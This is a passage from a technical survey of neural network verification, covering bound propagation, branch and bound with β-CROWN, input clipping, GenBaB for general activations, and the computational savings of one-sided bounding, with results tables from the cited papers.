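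The earlier SDP-CROWN method intersects the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. A weight matrix usually rotates and stretches this ellipsoid, so SDP-CROWN has to enclose the result in a new axis-aligned one, which can be far too wide if the rotated ellipsoid is very thin in some direction. The 2026 method also keeps the rotated shape, as the set of all Wx + b for x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. This set is exact in the first layer, and in later layers its only geometric loss comes from earlier layers.

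For this smaller set, the method needs a linear function g·z + h that never exceeds c·ReLU(z), where c contains the coefficients from the backward pass. SDP-CROWN takes the slopes g from α-CROWN, but the new method is free to choose any g and computes a constant h that makes the bound sound. The tightest constant would require an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of a big, dense matrix M, and optimising this exactly is too slow. The method replaces the eigenvalue with the largest of the row sums

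Mᵢᵢ + Σ (sⱼ/sᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|, summed over all j other than i,

or with zero if they are all negative. The eigenvalue can never exceed this number, whatever positive scaling factors s one chooses, so gradient ascent can optimise s together with g. In convolutional layers most entries of M are zero, which keeps the computation manageable. The same recursion can also bound hidden neurons, so the method is not limited to the final bound.

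The table gives the percentage of images verified on three of the networks tested. The attack column gives the highest percentage that any verifier could reach, and β-CROWN is a version of CROWN that includes branch and bound.

| Network | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 3% | 42% | 29.5% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
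| MNIST, adversarial training | 0% | 33% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (CNN-A-Adv) | 0.5% | 9% | 12.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

On the first of these networks, the method took about 10 seconds per image without branch and bound, compared with 109 for β-CROWN. The improvement over SDP-CROWN is much smaller, between 2 and 11.5 percentage points, on networks trained to limit how strongly the output reacts to small input changes. SDP-CROWN's ellipsoids are already nearly tight on those networks. The main experiments use only Euclidean balls as input sets, so they don't show whether the method would help as much with the boxes used in most verification benchmarks.

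## Branch and bound: lower bounds prove cases, counterexamples refute them

The bounds so far apply to the whole input set. If the best of them is still negative, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one. The cases are easier because their input ranges are narrower or fewer of their neurons are unstable. Branch and bound keeps dividing until the verifier has proved every case or found a counterexample.

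### The loop

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input set. For the standard question of whether f is always positive, it repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on f for it.
2. If the bound is positive, the property holds throughout the case, so discard it.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the case. If f is zero or negative for any of them, stop, because the property is false.
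4. If no such input turns up, split the case in two and put both parts on the list.

An empty list means the property is true. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". The cases don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can bound many at once. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, it can bound tens of thousands at once when the cases are small boxes of inputs.

### Where the two bounds on the minimum come from

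The loop maintains a lower and an upper bound on the minimum of f. The lower bound is the smallest of the bounds that bound propagation computes for the cases, so a proof needs a positive lower bound for every case. The upper bound is the smallest value of f found so far by running the network on individual inputs, and a single counterexample in any case refutes the property. No step uses an upper bound on the output that holds for every input in a case.

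A good input to try is the one that minimizes the relaxed problem, as in the older verifier BaBSR, which De Palma and colleagues describe. On the running network, the linear program with interval hidden bounds has its minimum of −40.69 at (2, 1.5), where the network's actual output is −33. The network's true minimum is therefore between −40.69 and −33. This doesn't settle whether the output stays above −40, so the verifier has to split.

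### Splitting inputs or neurons

An input split cuts the range of one input in two, which can shrink all the hidden intervals and so tighten the relaxations. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. Halving the range of one pixel value changes little in an image with thousands of them. De Palma and colleagues cite earlier evidence that splitting neurons works better than splitting inputs for convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons.

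A neuron split creates one case in which a ReLU's input z is at least 0 and another in which it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ cases, so the splitting must end.

Input splits may go on forever if a property holds with nothing to spare. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example

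max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), for x and y in [0, 1].

The output never exceeds 1. But any box around the corner (1, 1) contains points on both sides of the line y = x, so the second neuron stays unstable and its chord pushes the upper bound above 1. Halving the box shrinks the excess but doesn't remove it. A limit of 1.01 could be proved, because repeated halving eventually brings the excess below 0.01.

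Hjort and Rezine cut the input set along the line y = x instead, which settles the question with one split. Their tool DCut takes such cuts from the linear bounds on unstable neurons. On 93.53% of the ACAS Xu problems, DCut needed fewer cases than ReluVal, a verifier that splits one input at a time. It was faster on only 11.58%, because it solves linear programs to find the new input ranges.

### Why a neuron split needs a multiplier

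Fixing a neuron's state makes its ReLU linear, but the backward pass still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs for which the neuron is in the other state. *Closing the Loop* warns that splitting on neurons may therefore not tighten the bound.

The running network has three unstable neurons, p1, p2 and q1. Splitting them gives only four cases, because two are settled early:

| Case | Output | Bound ignoring the splits | Bound with a multiplier |
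|---|---|---|---|
| q1 inactive | q2 | 0 | not needed |
| q1 active, p1 inactive | 5 ReLU(p2) | 0 | not needed |
| q1 and p1 active, p2 inactive | −6p1 | −42 | −33 |
| q1, p1 and p2 active | −6p1 + 5p2 | −68 | −33 |

In the third case, the output is −6(2x1 + x2), which is lowest at (2, 3). But p2 is 6 at that point, so the point belongs to the fourth case. The fourth case's bound of −68 comes from (2, −1), where p2 is −10, so that point belongs to the third case. Every ReLU is now linear, leaving nothing to split, but the pass still cannot prove that the output stays above −40. The −68 is worse than the −42 that the pass gives with α = 0 before it splits p2.

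β-CROWN, the method of *Beta-CROWN*, fixes this with one non-negative number β for each split. In the third case p2 is never positive, so adding βp2 to the expression can only lower it, and the result is still a valid lower bound for that case:

output ≥ −6p1 + βp2 = −(12 + 3β)x1 + (4β − 6)x2.

At β = 1.5 the x2 term disappears, leaving −16.5x1, which is at least −33. In the fourth case p2 is never negative, so the method subtracts βp2 instead:

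output ≥ −6p1 + (5 − β)p2 = −(27 − 3β)x1 + (14 − 4β)x2.

Here β = 3.5 removes the x2 term, so the bound is again −16.5x1, which gives −33. The splits on p1 and q1 also have multipliers, but their best value is 0.

The output is never negative in the other two cases, so it is at least −33 on the whole box. This bound is the exact minimum, so the proof is complete. The output therefore also stays above −40.

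In a general network, the backward pass applies a layer's lines as usual. It then subtracts β from the coefficient of z if the case has z ≥ 0, or adds β if it has z ≤ 0, and continues to the previous layer. This adds very little computation. β is a Lagrange multiplier, and any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so gradient ascent can adjust the multipliers together with the slopes α. In the third case, β = 1 gives −36, while β = 3 is too large and gives the looser bound −48. With the hidden bounds fixed, the best multipliers and slopes give a bound equal to the minimum of the linear program that includes the split constraints.

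Optimising slopes can give the same bound as optimising multipliers. If the verifier leaves p2 unsplit in the running example, the output with p1 and q1 active is −6p1 + 5 ReLU(p2). Replacing ReLU(p2) with the lower line 0.3p2 gives −6p1 + 1.5p2, the same function as in the two split cases. An optimised slope therefore reaches the bound of −33 without splitting p2.

Multipliers also let the verifier discard cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and two neurons have the inputs x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5. Either can be positive, but not both at once, so no x makes both neurons active. In that case, giving the two splits the same multiplier β subtracts β(x − 0.5) + β(−x − 0.5), which equals −β. The bound therefore rises by β, and a large enough β makes it positive, so the verifier discards the case. CROWN without multipliers cannot do this, and *Beta-CROWN* notes that CROWN then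 needs a slow linear programming solver to be complete. With multipliers, bound propagation and neuron splits are enough for completeness on a ReLU network.

### Which neuron to split first

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) stresses that the choice of neuron determines how fast a verifier reaches an answer. The running network illustrates this for the property that the output stays above −40. The table gives the bounds after a single split, with the best slopes and multipliers and the original interval bounds for the other neurons:

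| First split | Active case | Inactive case |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | −36.75 | 0 |
| p1 | −39.75 | −31.5 |
| p2 | −40.69 | −40.69 |

Splitting q1 or p1 proves the property immediately, but splitting p2 doesn't help because both cases keep the bound already reached with the optimised slope.

Testing a split on every neuron in a large network would take too much computation, so BaBSR ranks neurons by a rough estimate of how much splitting each one would raise the lower bound. Filtered smart branching, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, takes the best few candidates from such a ranking, computes actual bounds for each, and chooses the split with the best result.

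### What β-CROWN achieved in 2021

*Beta-CROWN* reports results on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit per property. The table gives the average time and, in brackets, the share of properties that timed out. BaBSR bounds each case with a linear programming solver, Fast and Complete is the α-CROWN verifier without multipliers, and BaDNB is the verifier of De Palma and colleagues.

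| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Fast and Complete | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

β-CROWN's averages are 20 to about 480 times lower than those of BaBSR. The figures for the other verifiers come from their own publications, so part of the difference may be due to hardware. On the base network, β-CROWN went through about 208,000 cases per property and BaBSR about 1,000, so its advantage there came from bounding each case far more quickly. These results used filtered smart branching. With BaBSR's simpler ranking, β-CROWN needed about 510,000 cases and 226 seconds.

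If the loop stops early, the smallest lower bound among the cases is still a sound lower bound for the whole input set. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of 200 images in about 21 seconds each, and attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be verified. A method based on semidefinite programming, which is a tighter relaxation, verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

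β-CROWN is still in use. Ladner and colleagues list it among the methods behind α,β-CROWN, a verifier in the 2026 competition, together with GenBaB and the cutting-plane methods GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the cases

When a lower bound is negative, the basic loop keeps only the number and discards the linear function it was computed from. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses that function to remove the inputs for which it already proves the property.

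On the running network, the first backward pass gave

output ≥ −1.75x1 − 0.875x2 − 35.875.

The right-hand side has a minimum of −42, which is too low to prove that the output stays above −40. But the right-hand side is above −40 wherever 2x1 + x2 is less than 33/7, so only the remaining inputs need more work. Those inputs have x1 ≥ 6/7 because x2 is at most 3, and x2 ≥ 5/7 because x1 is at most 2, so the box shrinks to about 16% of its original area.

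On the smaller box, p1 is at least 17/7, so it is now stable. Interval propagation gives new bounds of −64/7 and 28 for q1, and a second backward pass with the best slope for p2 gives an output bound of about −35.95. This proves the property without splitting. The new bound holds only on the smaller box, but the first pass already proved the property on the rest.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because it replaces the remaining region with the smallest box around it. A formula gives the new end of each input range, so this step takes almost no time. The linear constraint can also come from a neuron split. In a case where z ≥ 0, the linear upper bound on z must also be at least 0, which restricts the inputs.

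Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and uses it to tighten the bounds of selected hidden neurons. In the example, it raises the lower bound on p1 from 17/7 to 33/7. With a single constraint, tightening one bound means maximising a piecewise linear function of one multiplier, and sorting the points where the pieces meet gives the exact answer. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and produced similarly accurate bounds.

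Verifiers usually leave hidden bounds fixed while they split, since recomputing them for every case takes too long. Clipping updates them with less computation. The table shows its effect on three benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting inputs. One of these, lsnc, concerns the stability of neural controllers. The relaxed version of clipping runs after each split and gives each half its own smaller box.

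| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only about a quarter, because each case took longer. On nn4sys, it took almost twice as long as no clipping. The number of proved properties rose by one on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two benchmarks.

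The gain is clearer on harder problems. For one property of a simulated quadrotor's controller, α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out after three days, while relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours and complete clipping in about 22. For a larger version of the problem, only complete clipping finished, after about 29 hours and almost 1.5 billion cases. Clipping also helps when the verifier splits neurons, raising β-CROWN's count from 119 to 126 on the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on the TinyImageNet one.

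### E-Globe: better upper bounds on the minimum

Clipping improves the lower bounds. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other part of branch and bound, the search for inputs with a low value of f. Verifiers usually run a gradient-based attack such as PGD, which moves an input step by step in the direction that lowers f. The attack takes milliseconds but can get stuck far from the minimum.

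E-Globe instead gives the problem to a nonlinear solver, with every ReLU written exactly. For an unstable neuron with input z, it introduces two numbers p and q such that

z = p − q, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and pq = 0.

At least one of p and q must be zero, so p equals ReLU(z). Any solution therefore describes a real run of the network, and its value is an upper bound on the minimum even if the solver finds only a local optimum. In practice, the solver allows pq to be slightly above zero, which changes the bound by less than 0.00001.

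On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation radius of 0.03, the upper bounds were on average 0.003 above the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for PGD. At a radius of 0.01, the averages were 0.0005 and 0.17. PGD is also reported as giving an upper bound for only 42% and 21% of the images, because runs without a counterexample were counted as failures. These percentages are too low, since those runs give valid upper bounds too.

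The full E-Globe verifier takes its lower bounds from β-CROWN and runs the slower nonlinear solver only once every several rounds. When it splits a neuron, it slightly modifies the previous nonlinear problem and starts from the old solution, which makes the solver two to five times faster. The solution also shows which neurons are active at a promising input, and E-Globe prioritises splits that match this pattern.

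E-Globe stops early in three cases. A negative upper bound gives a counterexample, a positive lower bound proves the property, and a gap between the bounds smaller than a chosen ε locates the minimum closely enough. The third case can leave the property undecided if zero lies inside the gap, and Li, Kazi and colleagues class their method as formally incomplete. The published algorithm mistakenly updates the overall lower bound with the larger of the two halves' bounds, but soundness requires the smaller. After the split on q1 above, for example, the overall bound should be −36.75, not 0.

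A better upper bound speeds up refutation and measures how much safety margin is left, but when a property is true, the verifier still spends its time raising the lower bounds. The evidence for the complete loop is also limited, because the published tests of its speed and of the new splitting rule use a single hard image.

### GenBaB: splitting other activation functions

Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its relaxation error, but no split does this for a sine, a tanh or a product of two neurons, because the function is still curved on both sides. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to such functions with a framework called GenBaB. Each split still tightens the linear bounds, but a finite number of splits no longer guarantees an exact answer.

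GenBaB chooses the splitting point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It computes these points once per network, for a grid of possible intervals, and stores them in a table. This took from 49 seconds for a sigmoid network to about 12 minutes for networks with many kinds of operations. To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates the new output bound for each candidate. It goes directly from the candidate to the inputs by reusing the linear bounds on hidden neurons from the first pass. GenBaB then uses multipliers to include the splits in the backward pass, as β-CROWN does.

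Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255, after removing those that plain CROWN could prove and those for which an attack succeeded. For four-layer networks with 100 neurons per layer, the number proved out of 100 rose as follows:

| Activation | Without splitting | Simple splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 58 |
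| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 49 |

Simple splitting always cuts an interval in the middle and ranks neurons by a generalised version of BaBSR's rule. Most of the improvement over simple splitting comes from choosing neurons better. On the sine network, that change alone raised the count from 9 to 56, and optimising the splitting points added four more.

GenBaB also handles vision transformers, which multiply and divide neuron values. On one of them, it verified 72 of 92 images, compared with 3 without splitting, but splitting only the network's ReLUs was enough to verify 70. Similarly, on a benchmark for planning the output of power plants, GenBaB proved all 22 properties for which an attack found no counterexample, compared with 21 when it split only ReLUs and 16 without splitting.

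## How much computation one-sided bounding saves

A verifier that needs only a lower bound on the output can skip the upper bound. This saves between almost none and half of the computation, depending on how the verifier gets the bounds for its hidden neurons. Larger savings come from merging the outputs into one and from skipping work in the hidden layers.

### Counting passes

A simple estimate measures computation in network evaluations, each of which multiplies a column of values by each weight matrix in turn. A backward pass, which bounds one quantity on one side, multiplies a row of coefficients by the same matrices in reverse order. This takes the same number of multiplications, so one backward pass requires about as much computation as one evaluation. Interval propagation requires about twice as much.

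Suppose a network has N hidden neurons and K margins. The hidden neurons generally need both bounds, because the chords depend on both, so bounding them with backward passes takes 2N passes whichever side the output needs. The output adds 2K passes for both sides or K for one. With N = 10,000 and K = 9, the totals in evaluations are:

| Source of the hidden bounds | Both sides at the output | Lower bounds only | Saving |
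|---|---|---|---|
| Backward passes | 2N + 2K = 20,018 | 2N + K = 20,009 | 0.045% |
| Interval propagation | 2 + 2K = 20 | 2 + K = 11 | 45% |
| Reused from an earlier case | 2K = 18 | K = 9 | 50% |

These savings are calculated rather than measured. For the running example, a network with four hidden neurons and one output, the values in the first row would be 10 and 9.

The forward mode falls between the first two rows when the network has few inputs. It gives every neuron two linear functions with one coefficient per input, which takes about as much computation as ten evaluations of the network for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. With 300 hidden neurons and four margins, dropping the margins' upper bounds reduces the total from 18 evaluations to 14. If backward passes bound the hidden neurons instead, the total drops from 608 to 604.

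The third row matters most for branch and bound, where verifiers usually keep the hidden bounds fixed while they split. Suppose a verifier spends 20,000 passes on hidden bounds at the start and then bounds one margin in each of 100,000 cases. Computing both sides of the margin would take 220,000 passes in total, and computing only the lower side would take 120,000. The search doesn't need the upper side, because it gets its upper bound on the minimum from concrete inputs.

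Optimising the slopes also increases the output bounds' share of the computation. By default, the bound propagation library auto_LiRPA optimises only the last layer's bounds (*Bound Options*). With 100 optimisation steps, bounding the nine margins takes 1,800 passes for both sides or 900 for one, not counting the gradients. If the hidden bounds take 20,000 passes, dropping the upper side saves about 4% of the total.

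### What the count leaves out

The model gives all passes the same length, but a pass for an early neuron crosses fewer layers. In a network with 1,000 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, the pass for a neuron in layer k multiplies by k − 1 matrices, so the average hidden pass takes as much computation as 0.45 evaluations. The hidden bounds therefore take 9,000 evaluations instead of 20,000, and the saving at the output rises from 0.045% to 0.1%.

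Convolutional layers shorten the early passes further, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the layer before it. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* describes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that multiplies only the coefficients inside these patches. In the paper's analysis of fully connected layers, total computation grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, which is consistent with the pass count.

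The model's operation count may also not reflect running time, because a graphics processor can run many passes at once. De Palma and colleagues, for example, compute the lower and upper bounds of all the neurons in a layer in parallel. If the processor has spare capacity, computing the second bound may add little time. If memory is the limit, computing only one bound leaves room for more cases in each batch.

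### Hybrid bounding and its price

The второй row of the table describes CROWN-IBP, which bounds the hidden neurons by interval propagation and uses backward passes only for the output. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares its running time with that of other methods on an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier. The paper's own method, linear bound propagation (LBP), closely resembles the forward mode. It goes back only one layer, then substitutes the linear functions of the inputs already computed for that layer.

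| Hidden bounds | Output bounds | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | 0.006 s |
| Intervals | Backward passes | 0.011 s |
| LBP | LBP | 0.027 s |
| LBP | Backward passes | 0.032 s |
| Backward passes | Backward passes | 0.25 s |

Backward passes for the output add 0.005 seconds, whether the hidden bounds come from intervals or from LBP. These times should include both sides, because the experiment compared the gap between the upper and lower bounds on ten scores. The experiment did not time one side alone, but if dropping one side halves the 0.005 seconds, it saves about 23% of the hybrid's time and 1% of the full backward method's. The cost model gives about 45% for the hybrid because it counts 20 separate output passes, which the graphics processor runs together.

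The full method's memory use is often a bigger obstacle than its running time because it stores coefficients between pairs of layers. For a small four-layer convolutional network, it needed more than 12 GB to verify one CIFAR-10 image. On a larger network, it exceeded the GPU's memory, and verifying one image on a CPU took about half an hour.

The hybrid avoids most of this computation, but its looser hidden bounds can matter a great deal in ordinarily trained networks. The GPUPoly experiments compared the hybrid with the full backward method on the 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, excluding images the network misclassified. DiffAI, like interval training, is a training method that makes networks easier to verify.

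| Network | Training | Images | Proved by hybrid | Proved by GPUPoly | Median time, hybrid | Median time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 0.13 ms | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 | 0.30 ms | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | DiffAI | 4,599 | 1,654 | 2,650 | 0.32 ms | 0.73 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | CROWN-IBP | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 | 0.27 ms | 3.83 ms |

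The hybrid is therefore nearly as good on networks trained with it, but it proves nothing on the two ordinary ones, so the 45% saving at the output matters little there.

Even on networks trained with intervals, the hybrid can do worse than intervals alone if it uses the wrong lower lines. Lyu and colleagues tested one such CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Intervals left 70.10% of the images unproved. The hybrid left 85.66% unproved when it chose between α = 0 and α = 1 by the area rule, but 70.01% when it used α = 0 for every unstable neuron. With α = 0, a backward step cannot loosen an interval bound, and Lyu and colleagues also prove that the full backward method's bounds are then never looser than the hybrid's. The area rule is the default in auto_LiRPA, so a user verifying such a network would do better to select the option that fixes α at 0.

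Training with CROWN-IBP uses the backward passes mainly at the beginning, when interval bounds are too loose to guide it well. The loss uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) · interval bound + β · hybrid bound.

The weight β starts at 1 and falls to 0. Once it reaches 0, training needs only the interval bounds.

### Loss fusion: one output instead of many

When the hidden bounds take little compute, most of the remaining passes compute lower bounds on the K margins, which the method then uses to evaluate the training loss. Loss fusion, which Xu and colleagues introduced for training, replaces these passes with a single pass that computes an upper bound on the loss.

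If r is the cost of an evaluation, Xu and colleagues give the cost of the hybrid as proportional to Kr without fusion and to r with it, which is the same growth rate as for intervals or ordinary training. The pass counts show what this means for data sets of different sizes:

| Data set | Margins | Evaluations without fusion | Evaluations with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 199 | 201 | 3 |
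| Downscaled ImageNet | 999 | 1,001 | 3 |

These counts leave out the gradients and the operations for the loss itself. The measured gains on CIFAR-10 are smaller than the counts suggest. Xu and colleagues timed one pass over the training data on four graphics processors, using the same batch size for every method:

| Network | Ordinary training | Intervals | Hybrid without fusion | Hybrid with fusion |
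|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 11.9 s | 22.2 s | 56.1 s | 33.4 s |
| ResNeXt | 14.8 s | 32.4 s | 132.7 s | 55.8 s |
| DenseNet | 22.1 s | 54.4 s | Out of memory | 90.8 s |
| WideResNet | 19.4 s | 43.7 s | Out of memory | 74.8 s |

Fusion reduced the time by 40% on the first network and 58% on the second, and it reduced memory use from 20.5 to 10.3 GB and from 43.7 to 18.6 GB. On Tiny ImageNet, training without fusion ran out of memory on all four types of network, so the speed-up could not be calculated. With fusion, training took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.0 to 3.1 times for training with interval bounds.

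The main gain was therefore that the hybrid could train on data sets with many classes. Without fusion, it could not have trained at all on Downscaled ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A network trained with fusion left 91.27% of the test images misclassified or unproved at ε = 1/255, which is poor but better than the 93.87% for an earlier interval-trained network.

The fused bound on the loss is at least as tight as the unfused one if both methods start from the same bounds on the margins, but in practice they don't. The method without fusion gets its lower bounds on the margins from backward passes, while fusion bounds the margins with intervals, so either method may give the tighter result.

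A fused bound is also a weak test of safety. If the loss stays below log 2, about 0.693, the terms e^(−m) inside its logarithm add up to less than 1, so each margin m must be positive and the classification is safe. But a safe classification can have a larger loss, such as about 1.46 for nine margins of 1. A verifier should therefore go back to separate margins after training.

### Skipping stable neurons

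If backward passes bound the hidden neurons, those passes take up almost all the computation, so reducing them can save the most. The simplest way to do this is to run interval propagation first and skip the backward passes for every neuron it proves stable, because tighter bounds on a stable neuron's input would not improve the lines that bound its output.

The saving depends on how many neurons can be proved stable. If interval bounds prove 95% of 10,000 neurons stable, the hidden passes fall from 20,000 to 1,000, but if they prove only 5% stable, 19,000 passes remain. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 95% of the neurons in an ordinarily trained network were unstable, whereas most neurons in an interval-trained network were always off and therefore stable. Skipping stable neurons thus saves the most computation on networks where simple bounds already work well.

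Some neurons are stable even though interval propagation fails to prove it. For these, the verifier needs only the bound that proves the sign. If half of the 10,000 neurons are like this and the verifier computes that bound first, it needs 5,000 passes for them and 10,000 for the unstable ones, or 15,000 in total. It can save more computation by stopping a pass as soon as the sign is certain.

### GPUPoly's early termination

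GPUPoly does this for whole layers at a time. Its coefficient matrix has one row for each neuron that it is bounding, and each step backwards multiplies the matrix by the weights of an earlier layer. The procedure for each layer with ReLUs is as follows:

1. Use the latest interval bounds to find the neurons that may be unstable, and copy only their rows into a smaller matrix.
2. Take these rows backwards, regularly inserting the known bounds of the layer reached so far to get provisional bounds for each neuron.
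3. Remove a row when its provisional bounds show that the neuron is stable.
4. Store the new bounds and rerun interval propagation on the later layers, which may reveal more stable neurons.

Graphics processors handle dense matrices best, so GPUPoly moves the remaining rows together after each removal and keeps a list of the neurons they belong to. If the matrix is too large for memory, GPUPoly processes the rows in groups. Early termination doesn't change the final result, because the removed rows could only have tightened bounds on neurons that are already linear. In the worst case, no row stops early and the extra checks add negligible time.

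The clearest evidence for the effect of early termination comes from networks with the same architecture but different training. The tested version of ResNet18, a residual network (one with skip connections), has 558,000 neurons. GPUPoly took a median of 397 seconds per image when this network was trained on adversarial examples, and 16.9 milliseconds when it was trained with DiffAI, even though the perturbation radius was about 16 times larger in the DiffAI case. On a smaller residual network with 311,000 neurons, the median was 11.7 seconds with adversarial training and 4.03 milliseconds with DiffAI. The GPUPoly paper attributes these differences to early termination, which usually succeeds on networks trained to be provable.

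When early termination fails on one of these networks, the running time can be orders of magnitude longer, so the average time for a large set of images may be far above the median. The comparison with the original DeepPoly also doesn't isolate the effect of early termination. On the convolutional MNIST network with ordinary training, the median time fell from 271 seconds to 0.266 seconds with the same number of images proved, but most of that gain must come from the graphics processor and the better handling of convolutions.

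### Dynamic back-substitution

GPUPoly's provisional bounds come from single numbers for each neuron, so they miss some stable neurons that a tighter check would find. In 2025, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues proposed in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* to use linear functions for the check. They describe their method as the first they know of to use stable neurons to speed up this kind of propagation, although GPUPoly had already removed rows on a similar criterion in 2021.

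The method first runs the forward mode, then starts backward passes for the neurons that may still be unstable. At each layer on the way back, it can substitute the forward mode's linear functions into the current expressions to reach the inputs without passing through the remaining layers. The resulting bound is usually looser than the one from a complete backward pass but tighter than the forward mode's own bound. If this bound determines a neuron's sign, the method stops computing both of that neuron's bounds.

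In the running network, the lower-bound pass for q2 starts with 2a + b. The forward lower functions of a and b are both 0, so q2 is at least 0 and its ReLU is stable. The method can then stop processing q2 without computing its upper bound. For q1 = 4a − 2b, the same check gives bounds of −36 and 28, so q1 could be negative or positive and both passes continue.

Dropping a neuron saves a multiplication for every remaining layer, but the check itself also takes time. Let sₖ be the width of layer k, with s₀ inputs. For passes that started at layer i and have reached layer j, the check costs about sᵢ · sⱼ · s₀ multiplications. Dropping η neurons saves about

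η(sⱼsⱼ₋₁ + … + s₂s₁ + s₁s₀).

The method estimates η with a quick calculation using only the known bounds of layer j, and runs the full check only if the check is expected to save more computation than it uses.

By this rule, the check is more likely to save computation when the property has few inputs. Suppose every layer has 1,000 neurons and the passes have reached the sixth layer. If the input set varies only the brightness of an image, s₀ is 1 and dropping a single neuron saves enough computation to make up for the check. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can vary independently, the check must drop at least 381 of the 1,000 neurons to save computation overall. Kouvaros and colleagues tested brightness changes and bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness across the image, so their results provide little evidence about the usual box around an image.

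The table shows the change in running time compared with standard back-substitution, with networks ordered from smallest to largest. Negative numbers mean the new method was faster.

| Network | Parameters | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyYOLO | 92,000 | Not tested | −4.5% | −51.3% | −1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, bias fields | 363,000 | +18.2% | −16.0% | −4.2% | 0% |
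| ResNet18 | 11.7 million | −2.3% | −16.2% | −37.9% | −38.6% |
| ResNet34 | 21.8 million | −1.4% | −5.1% | −23.9% | −35.4% |

Kouvaros and colleagues summarise the savings as up to 40% on large models and little or nothing on small ones. This is broadly right, but the largest gain is on the smallest network, TinyYOLO, at one radius. The gains depend as much on the radius as on network size. At large radii few neurons are stable, so the checks mostly waste time. At very small radii the forward mode already proves most neurons stable in the smaller networks, so there is little computation left to drop. The ResNets are deep enough that their forward bounds stay loose even at these radii.

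The speedup depends heavily on the rule for when to run the check. Without the rule, the largest gain on ResNet18 was 9.2%, and ResNet34 became slightly slower at every radius. But on the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.01, following the rule added 18.2% to the running time, more than the 10.2% added by checking at every step.

The bounds used for later computations are as precise as before, so the only possible loss is time. Kouvaros and colleagues also added the method to Venus, a complete verifier, where it reduced the running time on the CIFAR-10 network by 16.5% at ε = 0.001. On ResNet18 at ε = 0.00001, the total running time fell by about a quarter, from 9,243 to 6,915, excluding five cases that ran out of memory. The gain was smaller where many problems timed out, since a problem that reaches the time limit takes equally long with either method.

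### Asking for one side in software

Setting `bound_upper=False` in auto_LiRPA skips the upper bound at the output. The library can then leave the coefficients for that side empty and skip the matrix products for that side. A separate argument supplies the matrix that turns scores into margins, so one call can return only the lower bound on every margin.

Other arguments control the hidden layers, where more of the computation usually is:

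- `method` selects intervals, the forward mode or backward passes for the hidden neurons. The value `CROWN-IBP` selects the hybrid.
- `interm_bounds` supplies finished hidden bounds, which the library uses without recomputing them.
- `aux_reference_bounds` supplies bounds that serve only to identify stable neurons. The library then recomputes the bounds of the unstable ones.
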